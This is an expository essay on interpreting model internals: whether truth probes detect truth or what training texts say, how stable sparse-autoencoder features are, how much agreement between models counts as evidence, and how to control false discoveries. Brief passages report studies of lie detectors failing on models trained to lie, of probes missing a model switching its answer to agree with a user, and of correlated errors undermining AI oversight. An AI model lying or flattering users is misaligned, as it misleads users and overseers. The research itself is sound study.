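Training a probe on statements labeled true or false does not ensure that it detects truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested such probes on the language model LLaMA. The probes classified 81–83% of statements about science correctly, but only 37–41% of negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated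 science statements to only 53–60%.

Levinstein and Herrmann's other objection applies even to a probe that handles negation. Researchers can label only statements whose truth people have already established. Among those statements, "true" picks out the same ones as "accepted by scientists", and nearly the same ones as "true and commonly believed". A probe that tracked either of these properties instead of truth would score just as well on the labelled data. It would fail only on statements where accepted opinion is wrong, which matter most to a researcher hoping for discoveries.

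### What later truth probes follow

Later work has partly answered the first objection. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of a Llama model. The probes classified negated sentences almost exactly backwards in early layers but did well on them in the middle layers. Depth can't fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers near the end of their model. They also used more complicated probes. Still, a failure on negation in one set-up doesn't show that the model lacks a direction that works for both affirmative and negated sentences.

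*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth probes generalise well, and *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) reports that changing activations along probe directions reliably changed the behaviour of large models. The change in behaviour is evidence that the models use these directions, but the directions may still represent what texts assert rather than what is true.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth and found that a probe for one kind generally worked for the others. One kind was truth in fiction, with statements such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". Frodo never existed, so a direction that marks both this sentence and facts about the boiling point of water as true can't represent agreement with the physical world alone, but it could represent agreement with the relevant texts.

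The probes' success also depended on the situation. They were little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. In another test, the user asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues counted true statements as the lies because they went against the request. A probe that tracked the facts should have scored close to 0 on this test, and one that tracked the user's expectations close to 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither consistently. A probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on each, which shows that there was a more general direction that the narrower training had missed. But pushing the activations along such a general direction slightly worsened the model's answers, so the model may not use it to answer correctly.

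Historical errors are a more direct way to separate belief from fact. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) collected false statements that a historical figure would have accepted, such as the belief of Charles Darwin's contemporaries that a luminiferous aether carries light. They matched these with false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected, and trained a Llama model to speak as each of 15 characters. On a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, the outdated beliefs scored 0.43, and true statements that people of the time accepted scored 0.86. The direction that separated outdated beliefs from other falsehoods was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003).

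So the model can represent "people believed this in 1882" separately from "this is true". But the model learned from modern texts, which say that the aether doesn't exist, so the experiment separates truth from past belief but not from present belief. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may measure how likely or coherent a statement is.

One can separate truth from what the training texts say by changing only the texts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* by training a model further on 40,000 invented documents supporting one false claim, mixed with ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. They repeated this for many false claims, then applied standard truth probes trained on general knowledge. The probes mostly classified the invented claims as true and the real facts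 as false, except for the most absurd claims, such as a wrong law of gravity.

This is strong evidence that a truth probe follows the training texts, because the probe's answer changed although nothing about real cakes had. Slocum and colleagues could still separate most invented claims from real facts with a stricter probe, which they trained on a mixture of implanted claims and tested on claims it had not seen. It failed on the most plausible ones, including all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended. Where it succeeded, it may have detected something unusual about the invented documents that would be missing for a misconception that has circulated for decades. The invented documents used more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do.

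Even readings of the model's own view call for caution. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) reports that probes that detected lies well when a prompt told the model to lie did much worse on models trained to lie. It concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

### Testing where belief and fact differ

A researcher can apply the lesson of these experiments to any probe or feature from a text-trained model. Train it on items where the facts and the texts agree, and test it where they differ:

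1. For each item, record separately what measurements show and what texts say. Take the second from a sample of texts like the training data, or from a survey of what people believe.
2. Put the items where the two agree in one group and the items where they differ in another. Match the groups for topic, length and negation, so that differences in wording can't explain the result.
3. Train the probe only on items where the two agree, and confirm that it works on other items of the same kind.
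4. Test it on the items where they differ, and count how often its output matches the facts.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with static word vectors instead of the model's activations.

If the static vectors do equally well, word statistics are enough to explain the result. For a quantity such as distance, the same test can use pairs of cities that are far apart but often mentioned together, like London and New York.

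*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that labels reflect what the researcher knows, and that a model may never have encountered the city of Bissau, for example. A probe that can only output "true" or "false" will still classify statements about the city as one or the other. The researcher should leave out items that are unfamiliar to the model or give the probe a third option, "neither".

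Items where belief and fact differ are hard to find. A famous myth is a poor choice, because the training data probably include many corrections of it. Better items come from measurements that contradict the texts the model was trained on and were published after its training data ended. If the model gets these right, it can't have copied the correction.

Suppose a researcher has a language model trained on farming texts and wants a probe for practices that raise yields. Field trials and farming texts agree about most practices. The researcher trains the probe on some of these, then tests it on 200 others and on 100 practices where trials and texts disagree, such as sowing by the phase of the moon. The invented results are:

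| Type of practice | Number | Probe output "raises yield" | Matches trials | Matches texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, and texts recommend it | 100 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Doesn't work, and texts advise against it | 100 | 6 | 94 | 94 |
| Doesn't work, but texts recommend it | 50 | 38 | 12 | 38 |
| Works, but texts advise against it | 50 | 16 | 16 | 34 |

The probe is right about 189 of the 200 practices (94.5%) on which trials and texts agree. Where they disagree, it matches the trials 28% of the time and the texts 72%. An ordinary test would hardly reveal this difference, because if texts are wrong about 5% of practices, the probe's accuracy on a representative sample is still about 91% (0.95 × 94.5% + 0.05 × 28%).

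However, the probe does more than repeat the texts. It matches the trials for 28 of the 100 disputed practices, but would match only five or six if it repeated the texts with its usual error rate of 5.5%. The model may have combined facts in a way no single text did, or its training data may have included specialist papers missing from the researcher's sample.

The low score also does not prove that the activations lack the right answers. The training items did not separate the facts from what texts say, so the probe may have learned whichever was more prominent. The researcher can add half of the disputed practices to the training data, labelled according to the trials, and test on the other half, keeping related practices in the same half. A large improvement would mean that the activations contained information about what works and that the first probe had missed it.

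Someone looking for new knowledge will be most interested in where the probe contradicts the texts. Among 1,000 typical practices, farming texts are right about 950 and wrong about 50. The original probe wrongly contradicts them on 5.5% of the 950, or about 52, and rightly contradicts them on 28% of the 50, or 14. So the probe is right in only 14 of the 66 disagreements, or 21%, even though its overall accuracy is 91%. That is far too low to advise a farmer to ignore the manuals, but it is about four times the 5% error rate of the texts on practices chosen at random, so the 66 disagreements would be good candidates for field trials.

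## Weighing agreement between models

Field trials take a season. In the meantime, a researcher who has found a moisture feature in one network can train a second network and look for the feature there. Finding it again may be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how easily a false pattern could have appeared in both networks.

### What to change between one model and the next

A second model can expose an error only if the error comes from something that the two models don't share.

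| What changes | In the crop case | Error that this can expose | Example of an error that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SAE's random seed | Train a second SAE on the same network | A feature that depends on the SAE's starting point | An accident of the network's training |
| The network's random seed | Retrain the network from new starting weights | An accident of one training run | A quirk of the network's design |
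| The architecture | Use a different design of network | A quirk of the design | A shortcut in the pictures |
| The training data | Train on fields in another country | A shortcut peculiar to the first collection | A flaw of the camera, if both countries used the same one |
| The kind of measurement | Use radar instead of photographs | A flaw of the camera | A confounder on the farms, such as deep soil |

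Changing the kind of measurement comes closest to Hacking's argument from instruments that work by different physical processes. It also requires the most resources, and most published comparisons vary only the random seed or the architecture.

### What agreement does to the odds

Suppose that a true pattern, once found in the first model, appears in the second with probability 0.8, and that a false one recurs with probability *r*. Finding the pattern again multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.8/*r*. Failing to find it multiplies them by 0.2/(1 − *r*). For a researcher who starts at 50%:

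| *r* | Multiplier if it recurs | New probability | Multiplier if it doesn't | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 89% | 0.22 | 18% |
| 0.7 | 1.14 | 53% | 0.67 | 40% |

When *r* is 0.7, a failure to replicate shifts the researcher's opinion more than a success does.

Adding more models may not help. Suppose that six in seven false patterns come from the shared training pictures and recur as often as true ones, 80% of the time, and that the rest are accidents that recur 10% of the time. Then *r* is (6/7 × 0.8) + (1/7 × 0.1) = 0.7. The second model multiplies the odds by 1.14, and a hundred further models that all show the pattern can raise the total multiplier only to 7/6, or 1.17. Agreement among that many models rules out an accident, but it doesn't distinguish a true pattern from a false one that comes from the shared pictures.

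### Features that depend on the SAE's seed

Paulo and Belrose found that 30% of features reappear under a new seed, but this figure depends partly on what counts as the same feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows their procedure, pairs the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity. It does this separately for the encoder and the decoder, and counts a feature as shared only if both pairings agree and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7.

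*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* used a looser rule that compares only the decoder directions. It trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed, and on average about 75% of the features in one SAE had a match in another. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. Stability also depends on how many features the SAE uses at a time. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when the SAE used 64 at a time, 56% when it used 128, and almost none when it used 256. Six statistics from a single run predicted, with an AUROC of 0.869, which features would be stable, which could help someone who can't retrain the SAE.

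A high average similarity can hide individual features that don't match. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes on a model of molecules and found an average similarity of about 0.90 between best matches, although strict recovery of individual features fell to 55–65%. The share of features recovered is more informative than the average, and the result for the specific feature in question is more informative still.

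An unstable feature isn't necessarily noise. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional region of the activations with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). No direction in the second set has a similarity above 0.67 to any in the first, so by the usual threshold none of the features match. Yet the two sets span the same space. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found something close to this in GPT-2, where the unstable features of different runs occupied largely the same subspace. Individually, though, these features mattered little, since removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

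If the moisture feature doesn't reappear in the second SAE, the researcher should test whether a combination of that SAE's features predicts soil moisture equally well. If it does, the researcher can still make the claim about a region of the activations, but no longer about a single feature.

Better training also makes SAEs more consistent between seeds. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced the encoder's single calculation with a separate search for the best feature strengths for each input. Compared with the average of six standard SAEs, this made the directions 17.6% more consistent and the strengths 35.9% more consistent. Both matter, because the strengths can vary between runs even where the directions are fairly stable (*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

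None of this bears on whether the feature is true of farmland, since a perfectly stable SAE would find the camera feature every time.

### Equally accurate networks that use different clues

Retraining the network itself can change what it relies on without changing its accuracy. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data but behave differently on other data (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020).

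Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is how many days a person stays infectious. Only this difference can be estimated from the early case counts. The rate is 0.20 per day both with β = 0.30 and *D* = 10 and with β = 0.45 and *D* = 4. The two models fit the first weeks equally well, but in the standard equations about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first model and about 12% in the second.

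Neural networks showed the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test pictures and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. Ten networks for diagnosing eye disease likewise varied more on pictures from a camera type absent from their training data than on the standard test.

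Models that disagree may all be using real regularities. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data. People inherit many genetic variants together, so each predictor used one variant from every cluster of correlated variants, and the choice differed between predictors. All did about equally well on British participants, but their accuracy varied far more on non-British ones, and accuracy in the first group was only weakly correlated with accuracy in the second (rank correlation 0.135). Each chosen variant was associated with eye pressure in the British sample, but that sample couldn't show which variants in a cluster would still be associated with it in other populations.

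In the crop case, one network might detect moisture from dark soil and another from leaf colour. Dark soil may still indicate moisture even if the second network has no feature for it. When several clues are interchangeable, a true pattern might recur with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8. With *r* = 0.1, its absence then multiplies the odds that the pattern is true by 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 instead of 0.22, so it is much weaker evidence against the pattern. The researcher can check by hiding the leaves in the training pictures and training the second network again. If a dark-soil feature now appears, the network had been using leaf colour instead.

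### How often language models share a mistake

For language models, researchers can estimate how often errors recur, because many questions have known answers. Raw agreement exaggerates the similarity of good models. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of questions. A fairer measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

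so an observed 91% gives 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to treat different wrong answers as disagreement and to take account of the models' confidence. They sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more capable the models, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't explain the trend.

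*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a larger 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI which of two responses was better. The three were right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Taking 92% as the accuracy of each, two of them should both be wrong on

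0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 4.8%

of the questions, instead of the 0.64% that independent errors would give. So when one model is wrong, the other is wrong with probability 0.048/0.08 = 0.60, and when one is right, the other is right with probability 0.96. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by only 0.96/0.60 = 1.6. With independent errors it would multiply them by 0.92/0.08 = 11.5.

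For a larger group, Hossain and colleagues convert the average correlation ρ into an effective number of independent models:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten smaller judges with ρ = 0.21 count as about 3.5 independent judges, and the three frontier models count as 1.4. Combining weak and strong models gave more independent evidence, because their errors had little in common. But a more independent panel of eleven that included weaker models was less accurate, with a majority vote that was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models.

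Kohli's nine models, from seven families, counted as about two independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the unanimous errors may be fair readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli defined the right answer as the one most of 100 people chose. That explanation is less likely for law exams. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

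Agreement between models is stronger evidence in some subjects than in others. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that four models from different families were unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 hard science questions and on none of 530 maths problems. Four of the six were genuine errors, and each came from a shared convention or assumption. In one case, all four models gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. This suggests considering what the models could have learned from the same textbooks. They are unlikely to make the same slip in arithmetic, but they could easily share a false belief about when to sow crops.

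### Do models converge on the world?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose a more hopeful explanation for agreement in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which is that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and the more of them a model must predict, the fewer ways it has to succeed without representing the world itself. If this is right, agreement between good models is evidence of truth.

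To test whether vision and language models represent the world in similar ways, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. The overlap was greater for better language models. This agreement is impressive because a model trained only on text can't have learned a camera's faults from pixels.

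Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that part of the trend came from the measurements. Some similarity scores rise by chance as networks get wider. Deeper networks also offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures, repeated the whole search many times, and took as their zero point a score *τ* that shuffled data rarely exceed:

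calibrated score = (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), or 0 if *s* is below *τ*

A raw score of 0.40 with *τ* = 0.35 shrinks to 0.08. This correction removed most of the trend in measures of the overall layout. For one of them, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The overlap between nearest neighbours kept its trend, with a correlation of about 0.85.

But which pictures count as nearest depends on the size of the collection. With 1,024 pictures to choose from, the ten closest to a photograph of a car may just be the other vehicles. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of this kind. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest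 1% instead of the nearest ten, the agreement between vision and language models held steady. This suggests that the two kinds of model agree about broad categories but mostly disagree about which cars are most alike.

This makes the hypothesis less useful for finding new knowledge. People already know the broad categories, and an undiscovered sign of drought would probably be a subtle difference between similar fields. Any agreement between models could also come from shared training data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) supports the hypothesis but acknowledges that fully independent training data are unattainable for today's large models and that separating the effects of shared data from those of a shared world is an open problem.

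Agreement between scientific models can be misleading. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Models that predicted the energies of materials more accurately were also more similar to the best model, as Huh and colleagues would expect. But on familiar materials, models with different designs and the same training data resembled each other more than models with the same design and different data. On large molecules unlike anything in most of the models' training data, nearly all of the models did badly, yet their activations carried almost the same information. They had all failed to represent the same details. A researcher who measured only agreement could have mistaken this similarity for convergence on the truth.

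### Two cell models that agree about the wrong thing

Kendiukhov's circuit-tracing study (2026) includes both a measure of agreement and an experimental test. Kendiukhov traced how features in Geneformer and scGPT, the models in the single-cell feature atlas, affect features in later layers, and grouped these connections by biological domain. The two models shared 1,142 pairs of connected domains, 10.6 times the roughly 108 expected by chance, so coincidence can explain fewer than one in ten of the shared pairs.

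Yet when Kendiukhov used data from cells in which scientists had silenced genes, the predicted direction of the effect was right only 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predicting the direction correctly for 13% of the effects and guessing the rest would give about the same accuracy.

These results are compatible because they concern different claims. One is that genes in two domains tend to be active together. A false pattern of that kind would have to arise separately in two networks with different designs, so *r* is low and the agreement is good evidence. The other is that one gene controls another. If a third gene switches both on, both models will still connect them. For the causal claim, *r* is then about 0.8, the same as for a true pattern, so the multiplier is 0.8/0.8 = 1 and the agreement doesn't change the odds of causation.

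A third model trained on similar records would leave them there too. A model trained on cells with silenced genes could change them, because a gene that is merely active alongside another stays active when the other is silenced.

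## Controlling false discoveries when screening thousands of features

A feature can also match the harvest by coincidence, and a researcher who screens thousands of features will find many that do. Suppose 100 of 10,000 features in the crop network are truly related to yield, and each test has a power of 0.8, meaning it detects a real relationship 80% of the time. At a threshold of *p* < 0.05, 80 of the 100 related features pass, along with 5% of the other 9,900, or 495. That makes 575 "discoveries", of which 86% are false.

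### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/10,000 = 0.000005. This keeps the chance of any false findings in the screen to at most 5%, but only about 4 of the 100 real features would pass. A power of 0.8 at *p* < 0.05 means that a real feature typically scores 2.8 standard errors from zero, and the new threshold requires about 4.6. Finding 80 of the real features at this threshold would take nearly four times as many fields.

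A researcher who plans to follow up a list of features can often accept a few errors in it, and how many depends on the use. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of *V*/*R*, where *R* is the number of features reported and *V* is the number of those that are false. (The ratio counts as 0 if the list is empty.) The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the FDR at or below a chosen target *q*. *Bon-EV*, a paper on multiple testing in genetics, sets out the rule:

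1. Sort the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *p*-value at rank *i* with (*i*/*m*) · *q*.
3. Find the highest rank at which the *p*-value is no larger than this limit. Report the feature at that rank and every feature above it in the list.

Here is the calculation for ten features and *q* = 0.1:

| Rank | *p*-value | Limit | Within the limit? | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
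| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.04 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.068 | 0.06 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.081 | 0.07 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.210 | 0.08 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.480 | 0.09 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.830 | 0.10 | No | No |

The fourth feature's *p*-value is above its limit, but the procedure still reports the feature because the fifth passes. Bonferroni at the same 10% level would apply a limit of 0.01 to every feature and report only two. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* points out that the two methods apply the same limit to the smallest *p*-value but different limits to all the others.

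The rule works because useless features have *p*-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a threshold of *t*, at most about *m* · *t* of them should pass. If the procedure reports *k* features, its threshold is *kq*/*m*, so about *kq* of the *k* should be false, which is a share of *q*. For the 10,000 features, assuming independent tests and real features of equal strength, the three rules would on average give:

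| Rule | Threshold for *p* | Real features found | False features reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 80 | 495 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, *q* = 0.1 | about 0.0002 | 18 | 2 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 0.000005 | 4 | 0.05 |

### Correlated features, rare features and many attempts

The FDR is an average, which is less reassuring when features depend on one another, as those in a network usually do. In the extreme case, suppose all 10,000 features were copies of one useless feature. They would all have the same *p*-value, so Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% would report all of them if that value was at most 0.1, and none otherwise. The FDR would be exactly 10%, but the researcher would get either no discoveries or 10,000 false ones.

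Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, found a milder version of this in biological data. They shuffled the group labels in real datasets, so that any finding had to be false, and applied Benjamini-Hochberg. In data on chemical marks on DNA, the procedure reported nothing for more than 95% of the datasets, but for the rest it sometimes reported as many as 20% of all features. In data on about 65 metabolites, it sometimes reported about 85% of them. Even a list of hundreds of findings can therefore be entirely false, although people tend to assume that some of it must be real.

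A stricter variant, Benjamini-Yekutieli, allows for any kind of dependence by dividing each limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, which is about 9.8 for 10,000 features. In the comparison by Kanduri and colleagues, it produced fewer and smaller bursts of false findings but also missed more real effects. Checking how strongly the reported features correlate with each other is worthwhile with any method, because thirty features that rise and fall together are closer to one finding than to thirty.

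Most SAE features are also inactive on most inputs. If a feature is active in only 12 fields, one exceptional harvest can decide the result, and *p*-value formulas that assume a large sample become unreliable. The problem is worse when an SAE splits one property across several features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that an SAE for GPT-2 Small spread one yes-or-no property of sentences over at least ten features, each active on a small and mostly separate set of sentences. If an SAE splits moisture the same way, each feature gets only part of the evidence, and all of them may miss the threshold.

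Correcting for multiple tests doesn't fix *p*-values that were wrong to begin with. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) simulated logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, with 500 observations and 200 variables. A variable with no effect on the outcome had a *p*-value below 0.05 in 17–19% of cases and below 0.001 in 1.5–2.3%. The second rate is around 20 times too high, and corrected thresholds are even smaller than 0.001. Shuffling the yields many times gives more trustworthy *p*-values, but as with random networks, very small values take many repeats, and reaching 0.000005 takes at least 199,999 shuffles.

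Analysts also rarely run just one screen. With 12 layers, 3 sizes of SAE and 5 ways to define a good harvest, there are 180 possible screens. If no feature is related to yield and the tests are independent, Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% will report at least one feature in about 18 of them. An analyst who publishes one of these 18 and doesn't mention the other screens has not controlled the FDR at 10%. To control it, the analyst can either correct the *p*-values from all 180 screens together or choose the layer, SAE and outcome using data kept out of the final test.

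### Choosing a feature and testing it on the same data

If 10,000 features are all useless, the smallest of their *p*-values will still average about 0.0001. So a researcher who picks the best feature and reports its *p*-value as though it were the only test will seem to have excellent evidence when there is none.

Statisticians call this double dipping. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated its effect by picking the candidate with the highest measured value and computing an ordinary 90% confidence interval for its true value. When there was no real signal, the interval contained the true value in less than 1% of 2,000 simulated datasets. When the signal was strong, it did so 89% of the time, because the candidate was then picked for its high true value rather than for noise in the measurement.

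Sample splitting avoids the problem. The researcher uses half the fields to choose features by any method, including intuition, and tests only the chosen features on the other half. Chance patterns in the first half do not tend to recur in the second, so the ordinary *p*-values are valid. If the researcher chooses 20 features, the correction needs to cover only 20 tests, and the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025.

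The two halves must be independent. Neighbouring fields share weather and soil, so whole districts should go into one half or the other. The crop network also learned from yields, and if it trained on the second half, its features may fit chance variation in those harvests. The second half must therefore contain only fields that neither the network nor the researcher has used.

Splitting also reduces power. In the opening example, suppose the researcher selects the features with *p* < 0.001 in one half of the data, then tests them in the other half using Benjamini-Hochberg at 10%. This finds about 3 real features, compared with 18 when all the data go into a single screen. If the search follows a rule fixed in advance, correcting for all 10,000 tests is the better choice. Splitting is worth the lost power when part of the search depends on judgement that can't be written down as a rule.

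*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) objects that testing a hypothesis on the data that inspired it doesn't inflate the error rate if the result that suggested the hypothesis is independent of the result that tests it. This is correct. A researcher can therefore discard features that are rarely active, or that have no clear description, without biasing a later test against yield, provided that nobody looked at the yields when discarding them. But the argument doesn't apply to a feature chosen for its correlation with yield, because the test would count the same correlation twice.

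Splitting the fields doesn't control false discoveries if the groups being compared come from the activations themselves. Suppose a researcher sorts fields into two clusters by their activations and tests which features differ between the clusters. New fields must also be assigned to clusters by their activations, so the features that influence the assignment will differ between the clusters whether or not the clusters mean anything. Cell biologists have the same problem when they group cells by gene activity and then look for genes that distinguish the groups. *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2022) explains why splitting the cells into two sets doesn't help, and *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting for Testing-after-Clustering* (2024) notes that false findings appear even when the groups are spurious.

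Data thinning can solve this by splitting each measurement instead of the sample. If a cell has 40 molecules from a gene, researchers can toss a coin for each molecule to get two counts of about 20. When the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the two parts are independent, so researchers can form the groups with one part and test them with the other. Thinning requires a known type of distribution, and nobody has established which type SAE features follow.

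Neufeld and colleagues also review methods that choose and test on the same data and then adjust the result for the choice. These methods work much better when the choice is made on data with a little noise added. In their simulations, this gave narrower confidence intervals than splitting the data, for choices of the same quality. However, each selection rule needs its own adjustment, which is impractical to derive for a search that includes reading the top examples and trying out labels.

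### Knockoffs

The tests so far ask whether a feature is related to yield on its own. If a leaf-colour feature merely accompanies a moisture feature, both will pass. Knockoffs address a stricter question, which is whether a feature helps to predict the outcome once all the other features are known. Barber and Candès introduced them in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014), and Candès and colleagues extended them to outcomes that depend on the features in any way. The method has four steps:

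1. For every feature, generate an artificial copy, its knockoff, without looking at the outcome. The copies must imitate the originals so well that swapping any feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged.
2. Fit one model that predicts the outcome from all the features and knockoffs together. Measure the importance of each feature, *Zⱼ*, and of its knockoff, *Z̃ⱼ*, for example by the size of their coefficients.
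3. Compute *Wⱼ* = *Zⱼ* − *Z̃ⱼ*. For a useless feature, *Wⱼ* is as likely to be negative as positive, because nothing distinguishes the feature from its copy.
4. Find the smallest threshold *t* above zero for which

(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

and select the features with *W* ≥ *t*.

The negative values in the numerator estimate how many useless features lie on the positive side. With *q* = 0.1 and invented counts, the calculation might look like this:

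| *t* | *W* ≤ −*t* | *W* ≥ *t* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 60 | 10/60 = 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 50 | 5/50 = 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 35 | 2/35 = 0.06 |

If these are the only candidate thresholds, the procedure stops at 0.2 and selects 50 features. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the ratio can't fall to 0.1 unless at least ten features pass, even with no negative values, so knockoffs at this target can't confirm a single moisture feature by itself.

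Copies made by shuffling each feature's values among the fields are easier to produce, but they don't work. Sesia, Sabatti and Candès (2019), in *Rejoinder*, give an example with two correlated features, only one of which affects the outcome. The useless feature still correlates with the outcome through the other feature, but its shuffled copy correlates with nothing. The useless feature would therefore score higher than its copy nearly every time and look important. A proper knockoff of it keeps the correlation with the other feature, which makes the comparison fair.

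Knockoffs have little power when features are nearly identical. If two features almost always take the same value, we can't tell from the data which one matters, and each one's knockoff will be almost equal to the original. Sesia and colleagues recommend testing such features as a group. A test of a group of moisture features would check whether the group adds anything to the remaining features.

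### An attempt on a language model

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to find SAE features in Pythia-70M that are related to a text's sentiment. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 features, and the procedure selected 129 at a target FDR of 0.1. If the method's assumptions hold, about 13 or fewer of the 129 should be false discoveries on average.

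Those assumptions are doubtful, because Enkhbayar generated Gaussian knockoffs, which match the averages, variances and correlations of the originals but follow a bell curve. An SAE feature is typically zero on most texts and positive on a few. Its Gaussian copy is almost never exactly zero and is often negative, so originals and copies are easy to tell apart. As a result, *W* may not be equally likely to be positive or negative for useless features. If it is positive more often, counting the negative values underestimates the number of false discoveries.

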